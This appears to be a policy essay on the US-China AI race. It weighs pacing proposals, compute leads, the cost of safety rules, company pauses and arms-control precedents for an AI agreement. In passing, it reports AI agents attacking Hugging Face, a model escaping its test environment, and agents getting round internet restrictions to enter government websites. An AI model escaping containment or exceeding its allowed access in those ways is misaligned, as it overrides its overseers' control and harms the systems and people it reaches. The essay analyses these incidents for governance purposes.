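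Arbel and Tokson say that AI competition has no finish line, and Anthropic describes it the same way. If they are right, the leader can always gain more by going further, which greatly weakens the best argument that a long lead would make it careful. A lead would still give it time, but it would have to decide to use that time for safety, perhaps because a law required it or because its own people were frightened.

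In at least one race for a dangerous technology, the leader found out how far ahead it was. Scientists in the United States began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, papers captured in Strasbourg showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project carried on at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and hardly anyone followed him. This isn't a clean test, because the United States was still fighting Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. But it shows that a government may keep hurrying after its rival has dropped out of the race, if it finds other uses for what it is building.

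### Several companies in each country

The discussion so far treats the United States as one competitor, but an American company may face the most pressure from another American company. The gap that matters in the 2013 model is the one between the best two teams, and in some fields the leading American companies are closer to each other than to China. For example, Anthropic's models were only slightly better than OpenAI's at hacking last spring.

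Adding competitors raises the risk of disaster. When teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is 42% for two bitter enemies and 67% for five teams under the same assumptions, because the best two of five are likely to be closer in capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely once somebody succeeds. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects to be worse off if the technology arrives.

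How the United States widens its lead therefore matters. Export controls that slow China do not relieve the competitive pressure among American companies. If one American company pulled far ahead of everyone, it would have room to be careful but would also be better placed to seize power. A rule that slowed all American companies equally would relieve the pressure among them but reduce the American lead over China.

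### What the models imply about widening the gap

| Model | Effect on the leader | Effect on the laggard | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Takes more precautions, in proportion to its lead | Can't win, so its conduct doesn't matter | Catastrophe is never worse than total defeat |
| Roussel and colleagues | More willing to pause | More willing to race, but less likely to win | Only the winner can cause a catastrophe |
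| Simpler example, 15% risk | Never races against a rival that holds back | Slightly less willing to race | Racing is dangerous whoever wins |
| Tan | Careful if it can verify a long lead | May deploy an unsafe system when about to lose | Holding back doesn't reduce the risk when both can deploy |
| Stafford and colleagues | Not the focus of the result | Holds back until it catches up, if it is weak or its rival only moderately hostile | Hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak |
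| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Has longer to wait, but may be less willing to slow if the risk is moderate | Races until it catches up | Profits keep growing with capability |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | Tends to stop earlier | Stops if it sees the leader stop and the risk is high | More technology is worth less to a firm whose rival is far behind |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | No more careful | No more careful | Each extra unit of capability is worth the same at any gap |

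## Whether a lead can be spent on safety

People who want to keep the American lead and people who fear the technology itself come closest to agreeing on the idea that a country that is ahead can slow down and use the time to make AI safer. The models of racing suggest that a lead gives a country time but doesn't always give it a reason to be careful. The idea therefore works only if the lead is long enough and somebody is willing to use it for safety.

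### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei argues for slowing down because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because of this self-improvement, and that every leading AI company should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

Under his plan, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check its training methods and finished models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with China. Meanwhile, the US would hold China back with chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security,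 according to Aditya Sinha's summary in The New Indian Express.

In November, Amodei added five principles for a law. One is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and government or licensed testers would be able to block training inside a company as well as the release of a finished model (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026).

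The evaluators are important because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors have, but their independence is doubtful. Amodei compares them with the examiners who work inside banks. Sinha objects that a public authority employs those examiners, whereas an AI company chooses its own evaluators and keeps a limited power to redact their findings. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason not to upset its client.

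The rate of progress is also hard to limit without a way to measure it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. OpenAI has proposed basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Turkish site Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. A waiting period is easier to enforce because an inspector can count days, but someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it.

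### An extra year or two

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also says coordinated pacing would provide time without sacrificing the American lead. These two claims are hard to reconcile if China continues at its own speed.

Suppose the US develops at a fraction $a$ of its full speed for $t$ months, while China continues as before. The US then reaches its new level $(1-a)t$ months later than it would have at full speed, and its lead shrinks by the same amount. A seven-month lead therefore allows at most seven months of total delay before China catches up, however gently the US slows down.

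An extra two years would require a lead of 24 months, which is the most that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 and far more than any current estimate. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so by his own figures the US could get at best the shorter of the two periods he wants. Even that might not be enough, because by the waiting-time formula the US needs a lead of 15 months to remove the excess if the frontier is only three months above the safe level and safety work moves at a fifth of the speed of capability.

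The calculation is different if China slows down too. Let $G$ be the American lead in months and $c$ China's speed as a fraction of its normal speed. As long as China is still moving faster than the US, the delay that the US can gain before losing its lead is

$$\frac{1-a}{c-a}\,G.$$

If the US has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed while China slows to three-quarters, the US can delay its progress by 14 months before China catches up. If China slows as much as the US does, it never catches up. Whether Amodei can have his extra year therefore depends more on how Chinese companies respond to an American slowdown than on the size of the lead.

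### How much China would slow

ChinaTalk argues that if American AI companies slowed down, Chinese ones would slow down considerably too, because benefiting from American progress has roughly halved their lag. It examines two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the US restricts what companies put into research, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, companies keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer for testing.

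ChinaTalk concludes that restricting inputs would eliminate a sizeable part of the US lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so companies can give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. Compute figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP) imply that American companies would fall back a little over three months if they gave up half their compute.

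If giving up half their compute sets American companies back by three months, it also delays dangerous capability by only that long. To delay it by a year, they would have to give up more than nine-tenths of their compute. Limiting the use of AI to automate research might delay it longer, since Amodei thinks such automation is the main reason progress has sped up, but the effect is harder to estimate.

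Delayed releases could preserve the lead or even widen it. In ChinaTalk's example, drafting is worth about six months to China. If American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. The estimates of drafting suggest a limit to this. If Chinese companies stay seven months behind the models they can see, and American companies hold back better ones for six months, the true gap is 13 months. China could stay that close with its own compute and ideas, so a longer delay would not widen the gap further.

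ChinaTalk doesn't count delayed releases as pacing, because companies keep advancing the frontier internally. Delays give defenders more time and keep new abilities away from criminals, but they don't prevent accidents during development. For example, The American Conservative notes that OpenAI had not released the model whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

Even if the US stopped completely, China might match it well before overtaking it. Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models, and at the current lag they might match them in about seven months. To go further, they would need their own compute and ideas, and IFP estimates that relying on those, they would take about 13 months to reach the level where the US stopped. The actual time is probably shorter, because better copied models would speed up Chinese research.

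One objection is that Chinese companies might not need American models, because a shortage of chips has led them to use compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect companies with less to discover better methods faster. That reply is reasonable, but the estimate of how much drafting helps Chinese companies still rests on little evidence.

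ChinaTalk thinks its findings strengthen the case that the US could regulate AI without an agreement with China. It expects American companies to lose some income, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

### Compute as the larger lead

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the US can do it without giving up too much of its advantage over China. He uses "pacing" to mean doing less research than possible, for instance under a cap on research compute, while continuing to run AI for customers. He thinks a few months' lead in models is worth much less than having nine times China's compute, an advantage that copying can't take away.

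By Parrack's figures, a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and does research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with about 29% of its research compute and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much research compute as the Chinese company, it would still pull ahead. Even if Chinese models became as capable as American ones, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack suggests that the US could then put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

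The figure of 1.9 does not fit the recent record well. A company working 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain almost six months on it every year, but Epoch AI's comparisons since 2023 show an average gap of about seven months, with no such steady growth. Chinese companies may make up the difference by drafting, in which case Parrack's argument depends partly on ChinaTalk's. The compute ratio may also have been smaller in the past, or extra compute may add less speed than Parrack thinks.

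Parrack also argues that a steady pace might be no slower in the end. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. This is plausible, but a company might also avoid such setbacks by containing its agents better, without slowing anything else.

He considers three ways in which the argument from compute could fail. One is that China might pool its compute when the US can't. If a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, four Chinese companies of equal size would together have slightly more. A single Chinese national project could therefore overtake the best American one, even though the US would still have nine times as much compute in total.

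Export controls might also fail while the US was slowing down. If Chinese companies could buy enough chips to cut the US compute advantage from 3.5 times to 2, the American speed advantage would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.4. The third possibility is that the US loses its lead by accident. Estimates of the gap differ by several months and some of China's best models may be private, so the US could think it was two months ahead when it was already behind. Its extra compute would then help it catch up, unless a Chinese system had begun to speed up China's research.

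Parrack's argument for using the time to protect against theft seems stronger than his figures on speed, because theft could erase the lead whether or not the US slows down.

### What safety rules cost

Many proposed safety rules would slow companies far less than pacing would. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated their cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal bill. All three would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

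He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run such tests, cost about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he allowed for training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1% of the training cost, and he added another 1% for the outside audits and chip tracking that campaigners might ask for next. After spending that 2%, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

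Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a drop in the advantage from 10x to 9.8x would shorten the US lead by three to six days. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the US would lose only one or two months.

His estimate doesn't cover a speed limit like Amodei's. If a company trained two frontier models a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each, it couldn't use its newest model for capability research for four to six months of the year. It could still use its older models, so it wouldn't lose all that time, but it would surely lose more than a few days.

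Alexander also thinks safety rules might strengthen the US lead. Rules that make companies protect their models against theft also keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. He considers export controls far more important than the cost of testing. He cites an IFP projection that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but ten times as much with it. Selling advanced chips directly to China would cut the ratio to about two. He criticises David Sacks and others for citing the race with China to oppose safety rules while trying to loosen limits on chip sales.

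### Whether companies have spent their lead

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Like Amodei's plan, the revised policy makes restraint depend on being ahead. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American and its lead over them is small, so it may seldom meet the condition for a pause.

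Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held back some work in the second half of the year. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the earliest of these pauses.

| Company and month | What it held back | Why | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier training | An unreleased model escaped its closed test environment | OpenAI resumed its largest planned run on 28 August |
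| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents got round internet restrictions and entered government websites | Unclear at the end of November |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next model | To protect its parameters and improve its alignment | January or later |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Its software for detecting misuse wasn't good enough | When the software improves |

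OpenAI paused after its agents had broken out, so its pauses show that an accident can make a leading company stop. They are weaker evidence that a leader will slow down just because it can. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal. It also says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

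A pause in training may cost less than it seems when a company is short of chips, because chips that aren't training a model could serve paying customers instead. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for GPT-6 Astra had forced OpenAI to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 plan.

Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence that a company will spend a lead, because Amodei says no incident or credible threat of one prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that he announced it less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

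A delay improves safety only if the company uses it well. According to Parekh, Anthropic says it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to teams working on alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 others following. It also reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, often with its models' help. Moving that many people could speed up safety work as well as slow capability progress. But these figures measure effort, not how much safer the next model will be. Amodei also calls the steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

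No company can slow AI development across the whole country, and President Trump refused to do it. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks slowing wouldn't endanger the American lead because China is too far behind, but he concludes that it won't happen while both governments reject it. The White House has since backed a voluntary accord that recommends outside evaluators, but no law so far requires anyone to use the lead for safety. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

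### Rivalry among American companies

Competition among American companies may use up the time gained from a lead over China, whatever China does. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If two of them are three months apart, a six-week delay would cut the leader's advantage by about half, while it would cut a lead of six to 12 months over China by between an eighth and a quarter.

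Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability. If Google continues at that rate while Anthropic waits, the frontier will advance almost as quickly as before, and a more cautious company will have less influence over it.

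Amodei partly accepts this. He says a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, because staff and customers reward safety, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. For example, Anthropic can persuade its rivals to copy its safeguards, but they also work faster in response to its newest model. He thinks the company's record justifies this trade-off, though he has a strong interest in that conclusion.

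An agreement among the companies could solve the problem, but Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Even so, Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September. Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver or, preferably, to regulate every leading American company, including any that won't cooperate.

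Critics see this as a cartel. The American Conservative argues that expensive rules would strangle new companies and protect Anthropic. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but thinks this is why the industry shouldn't regulate itself. A cartel is a real danger if companies set their own limits in private, but less of a danger under the law Amodei proposes, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader most and let others catch up. That weakens the charge of favouritism, but it also means the US could lose ground to Chinese companies.

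Sacks has a different objection. He says that the two leading companies need no permission to slow down and that legal liability already gives them a reason to be careful. Either company could slow down alone, as Anthropic has, but neither can make the other or Google follow. Liability is also of limited use against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, since a bankrupt company can't pay for all the damage.

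### Slowing down while widening the lead

In a May paper on competition with China, Anthropic urged the US and its allies not to squander their advantage. Four months later, Amodei proposed using some of that advantage for safety. Sinha says Amodei's plan does not resolve the tension between slowing the US down and widening its lead over China.

The plan can do both because it would slow the United States with one set of measures and China with another. If the US developed at half speed for a year while China carried on as before, the US would lose six months of its lead. It might regain some of that by stopping chip smuggling. Alexander cites an IFP projection that smuggling cuts the American advantage in new compute from 31 times to ten, a difference worth about five months by IFP's rule. With both measures, the US would have delayed the frontier by six months and lost about one month of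 its lead.

An American slowdown would reduce the lead immediately, while stopping smuggling would affect only the supply of new chips, so the full five months would take years to appear. Rules on renting chips abroad and measures against distillation could work sooner, but Chinese companies have already found ways around earlier versions of both. If Washington slowed first and the controls then failed, the US would have given up a lead it couldn't quickly rebuild. Tightening security and controls first, then slowing down as they took effect, would be safer, but the US would wait longer for the safety benefit, and Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm could be only months away.

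## Whether a lead helps or hinders an agreement with China

A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead allows. If China slowed too, the US could wait longer without falling behind, so a lot depends on whether Beijing would agree. Anthropic's May paper on competition with China argues that talks go best when the US has a large advantage. The claim suits a company with Chinese competitors, but many American officials share it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the objection that China won't sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

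### What a lead does to the terms

An invented example shows when each claim holds. Suppose each country rates being ahead at 100, being behind at 40 and a loss of control at 0. Without an agreement there is a 15% chance of losing control and, if that doesn't happen, a chance $q$ that China overtakes the US. An agreement removes the risk and leaves China a chance $x$ of overtaking. If the agreement freezes the present order, $x$ is 0, and if it lets the two compete as equals, $x$ is 0.5. China does better by signing if

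$$40 + 60x \ge 0.85\,(40 + 60q),$$

and the US does better by signing if

$$100 - 60x \ge 0.85\,(100 - 60q).$$

| China's chance of overtaking without a deal | Lowest chance China would accept in a deal | Highest chance the US would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 33.5% |
| 20% | 7% | 42% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 67.5% |

In every row, some agreement suits both countries. A larger American lead worsens the terms for China, but the range of terms both would accept comes from the danger of losing control of AI. If both governments put that danger at 1%, the range in the last row shrinks from 35 percentage points to about two.

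In this example, China accepts permanent second place only if its chance of overtaking the US is below about 12%. Anthropic is therefore right if the lead is so large that Beijing has almost given up on catching up. Otherwise, Salib and Goldstein are right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

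Disagreement about the gap can also prevent a deal. If Washington puts China's chance of winning at 10%, it will accept an agreement that gives China a share of at most 33.5%, while Beijing will demand at least 41% if it puts its own chance at 60%. A lead helps most when both governments agree on its size, but current estimates differ by several months.

Whether a trailing government would accept a freeze also depends on how it values second place. If it expected the winner to dominate it, it might rate being behind at 0, no better than a loss of control. It would then refuse any freeze as long as it had some chance of overtaking. Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that whoever wins AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If Chinese leaders believe him, they have less reason to accept second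 place.

A lead can help by making the leading government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Trading throttling for pacing

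Salib and Goldstein want the US to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development so that it can secure a mutual agreement. Their title describes this as trading throttling for pacing. China would then compare the agreement with being throttled, which would be worse for it than the present. In the example above, a threat to cut China's chance of overtaking from 20% to 10% lowers the least it would accept from 7% to zero.

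The most obvious ways for Washington to throttle China's AI progress are to tighten controls on chips, chipmaking machines and rented compute, and to strengthen measures against distillation. As with any use of export controls for leverage, the threat works only if China believes Washington would drop it in return for a deal.

The US offer therefore matters as much as the threat. At a minimum, the US would have to slow its own companies and give China a way to check that they had slowed. It could also relax some existing controls. China might accept if it feared losing control of AI and thought throttling would hurt it more than a shared limit. It would be less likely to accept if it expected to make its own chips soon, or thought the US would throttle it later anyway.

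Recent American policy has put pressure on China without offering to ease it in exchange for an agreement. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent kept the safety talks separate from the competition. He said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he didn't describe the new limits as something China could negotiate away.

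Bessent also said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it is trying to develop its own. Permission to buy H200s may therefore be a weak offer. Chinese companies may still lack enough chips, since Beijing may prefer them to buy domestic ones even when American chips would be more useful. Access to rented compute might be a stronger offer, because Chinese companies were already using it to train their best models.

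Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Salib and Goldstein's trade would make that separation hard to keep. Sun's approach makes talks easier to start, but it leaves Washington less to offer if they turn to limits on capability.

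Some Americans are more confident than Salib and Goldstein that pressure will work. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* makes that case in its title. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a targeted dialogue alongside "maximum pressure", but doubts that Beijing is willing to make robust safety commitments or keep them. If those doubts are justified, China might sign an agreement under pressure and then not comply with it.

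### Nuclear arms control with and without parity

The Townhall columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that the US and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One anonymous remark is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it raises the question of whether a weaker country can trust an agreement with a stronger one.

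The US had a nuclear monopoly in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, inspect every country, and punish violations, with no country able to veto the punishment. The US would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the plan failed because of its opposition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project and admit inspectors while the US still had bombs, and afterwards only the US would have known how to make them.

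The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the US in long-range missiles. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers each had. The Soviet Union was allowed about 2,350 launchers and the US 1,710, but the US had more warheads and bombers, so each government could tell its public that it was not behind.

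Parity can't explain the whole difference between the results in 1946 and 1972, although the comparison appears to support Salib and Goldstein. By 1972, Stalin was dead, both countries could survive a first strike and retaliate, and both had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow also had a hostile China on its border and wanted better relations with the West. Satellites could count missile silos, so neither country had to admit inspectors. SALT also required much less than the Baruch Plan would have, and because it didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, both arsenals kept growing.

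Proposals from the years in between provide a better test, because the US was then well ahead but no longer had a monopoly.

| Proposal | American position | Would it have frozen Soviet inferiority? | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Monopoly | Yes | Rejected |
| Emergency hotline, 1963 | Large lead | No | Accepted |
| Ban on tests above ground, 1963 | Large lead | Only slightly, since tests underground could continue | Accepted |
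| Freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, 1964 | Large lead | Yes | Rejected |
| SALT, 1972 | Rough parity | No | Accepted |

While the Soviet Union was behind the United States, it accepted agreements that reduced a shared danger without locking in the US lead. It rejected a freeze at first but accepted one after it had caught up. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and Moscow had other objections to the freeze in 1964, especially to inspections. But the pattern suggests that an agreement's content matters more than whether one country is ahead when it is proposed.

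China has also opposed nuclear limits when it was behind. In 1963, when it had no bomb, it denounced the test ban as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. China, Russia and the US agreed in Shenzhen this November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the state newspaper Global Times. But the newspaper called three-way nuclear negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage because China's arsenal is so much smaller. Beijing might well make the same objection to a freeze on AI.

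### What the two governments have agreed so far

Official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls this a modest accord. It didn't require either government to give up a capability it was known to want, or give either a way to verify the other's compliance.

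Trump and Xi agreed to launch a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September, during trade talks in the US. Later that month, the two presidents met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" (SI), Trump's name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

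Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thinks one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and provide technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also interviewed by VOA, thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

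Such a channel could reduce the danger of war, because a government might otherwise think an escaped agent's attack on its systems was deliberate. But the channel works only if someone notices the incident, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice theirs this year. The receiving government also has to believe the warning, since an attacker could claim a deliberate attack was an accident.

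Bessent set out his aims for the next talks on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. None of this would slow either country's AI development. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had urged the two countries to go further and discuss pacing in the September round.

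Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved. That is broader than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

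The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the next round of the official dialogue. The Taiwanese news site udn (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set that round for 27 November. It remains unconfirmed whether the round took place and what came of it. The clearest known result of the November diplomacy is therefore an oral understanding that the two governments describe differently.

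This record doesn't show whether a lead helps. The US was ahead throughout, so there is no period of parity for comparison. The presidents met despite the new chip rule, which is evidence that pressure doesn't make talks impossible. But neither government is known to have accepted any limit on how capable its AI may become, so there is no evidence that American pressure can produce one. The summer's AI incidents and the presidents' wish for stable relations may explain the more frequent talks in 2026 better than the size of the gap does.

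### What Chinese officials and researchers say

Chinese officials accept that AI could escape human control. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, also lists loss of control as a risk. Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

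Beijing complains about who sets the rules for AI and who gets the technology. On 16 November, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed ideological lines and exclusive circles, according to a report in the state-run China News Service by 曾 (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Three days earlier, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for more dialogue on AI and criticised the overuse of security to justify restrictions, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

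A questioner also asked the ministry in September whether China was changing its approach. The questioner said that China had favoured broad cooperation among many countries, including ethical rules, while the new mechanism seemed closer to the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and warnings. The Russian agency Sputnik reports in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) that the spokesman Guo Jiakun didn't answer directly, but said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. At the same briefing he called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

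Public statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign, because a country that is behind benefits from sounding cooperative and from rules that would open up the leader's technology. Still, in its statements China has consistently welcomed talks between equals about shared risks and objected to arrangements that keep it behind. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the US seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while the US keeps its technological advantage. That fairly describes what Bessent says, and it is close to the agreement that Salib and Goldstein think China will refuse.

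### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

The case for threatening China assumes that China is in a race it could give up. A speaker on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that China is running several races at once. Its companies try to keep pace with American models, but they also want to build smaller, cheaper models and gain as many users as possible, partly by giving models away. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it sets no target date for superintelligence.

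Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He may have said this to attract staff and investors, as American executives do, and it doesn't show that the state has adopted the goal. On the other hand, a focus on cheap models could be a response to the shortage of chips. A country without enough compute for an all-out race would behave much like one that didn't want to race, so China's behaviour after getting more chips would be better evidence of what it wants.

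If Beijing decided to pool its leading companies' compute in one project, that would be strong evidence of a race, unlike heavy spending on factories and cheaper chatbots. Until there is better evidence, the most defensible view is that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with the frontier while the government focuses more on spreading AI through the economy.

If China is not racing to build superintelligence, it might give up little by agreeing not to build it. But threatening to throttle China's whole AI industry could in that case backfire, by convincing Chinese leaders that superintelligence is valuable and that the US is trying to keep it from them. If China is racing, the threat has a clearer purpose, but Beijing also has a stronger reason to cheat on an agreement.

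### What each agreement would have to verify

Coordination with authoritarian governments is the last step in Amodei's three-step plan, and he says it must take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously. Agreements could range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Agreements that restrict more require each government to know more about what the other's companies do in private.

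| Agreement | What each country would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | Models refuse to help, and the state has no secret weapons programme | Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, and laboratories are easy to hide |
| Common tests before release | Companies run the tests and act on the results | Dangerous models may never be released |
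| Human control of major military actions | A person makes the decision | An outsider can't see who or what gave the order |
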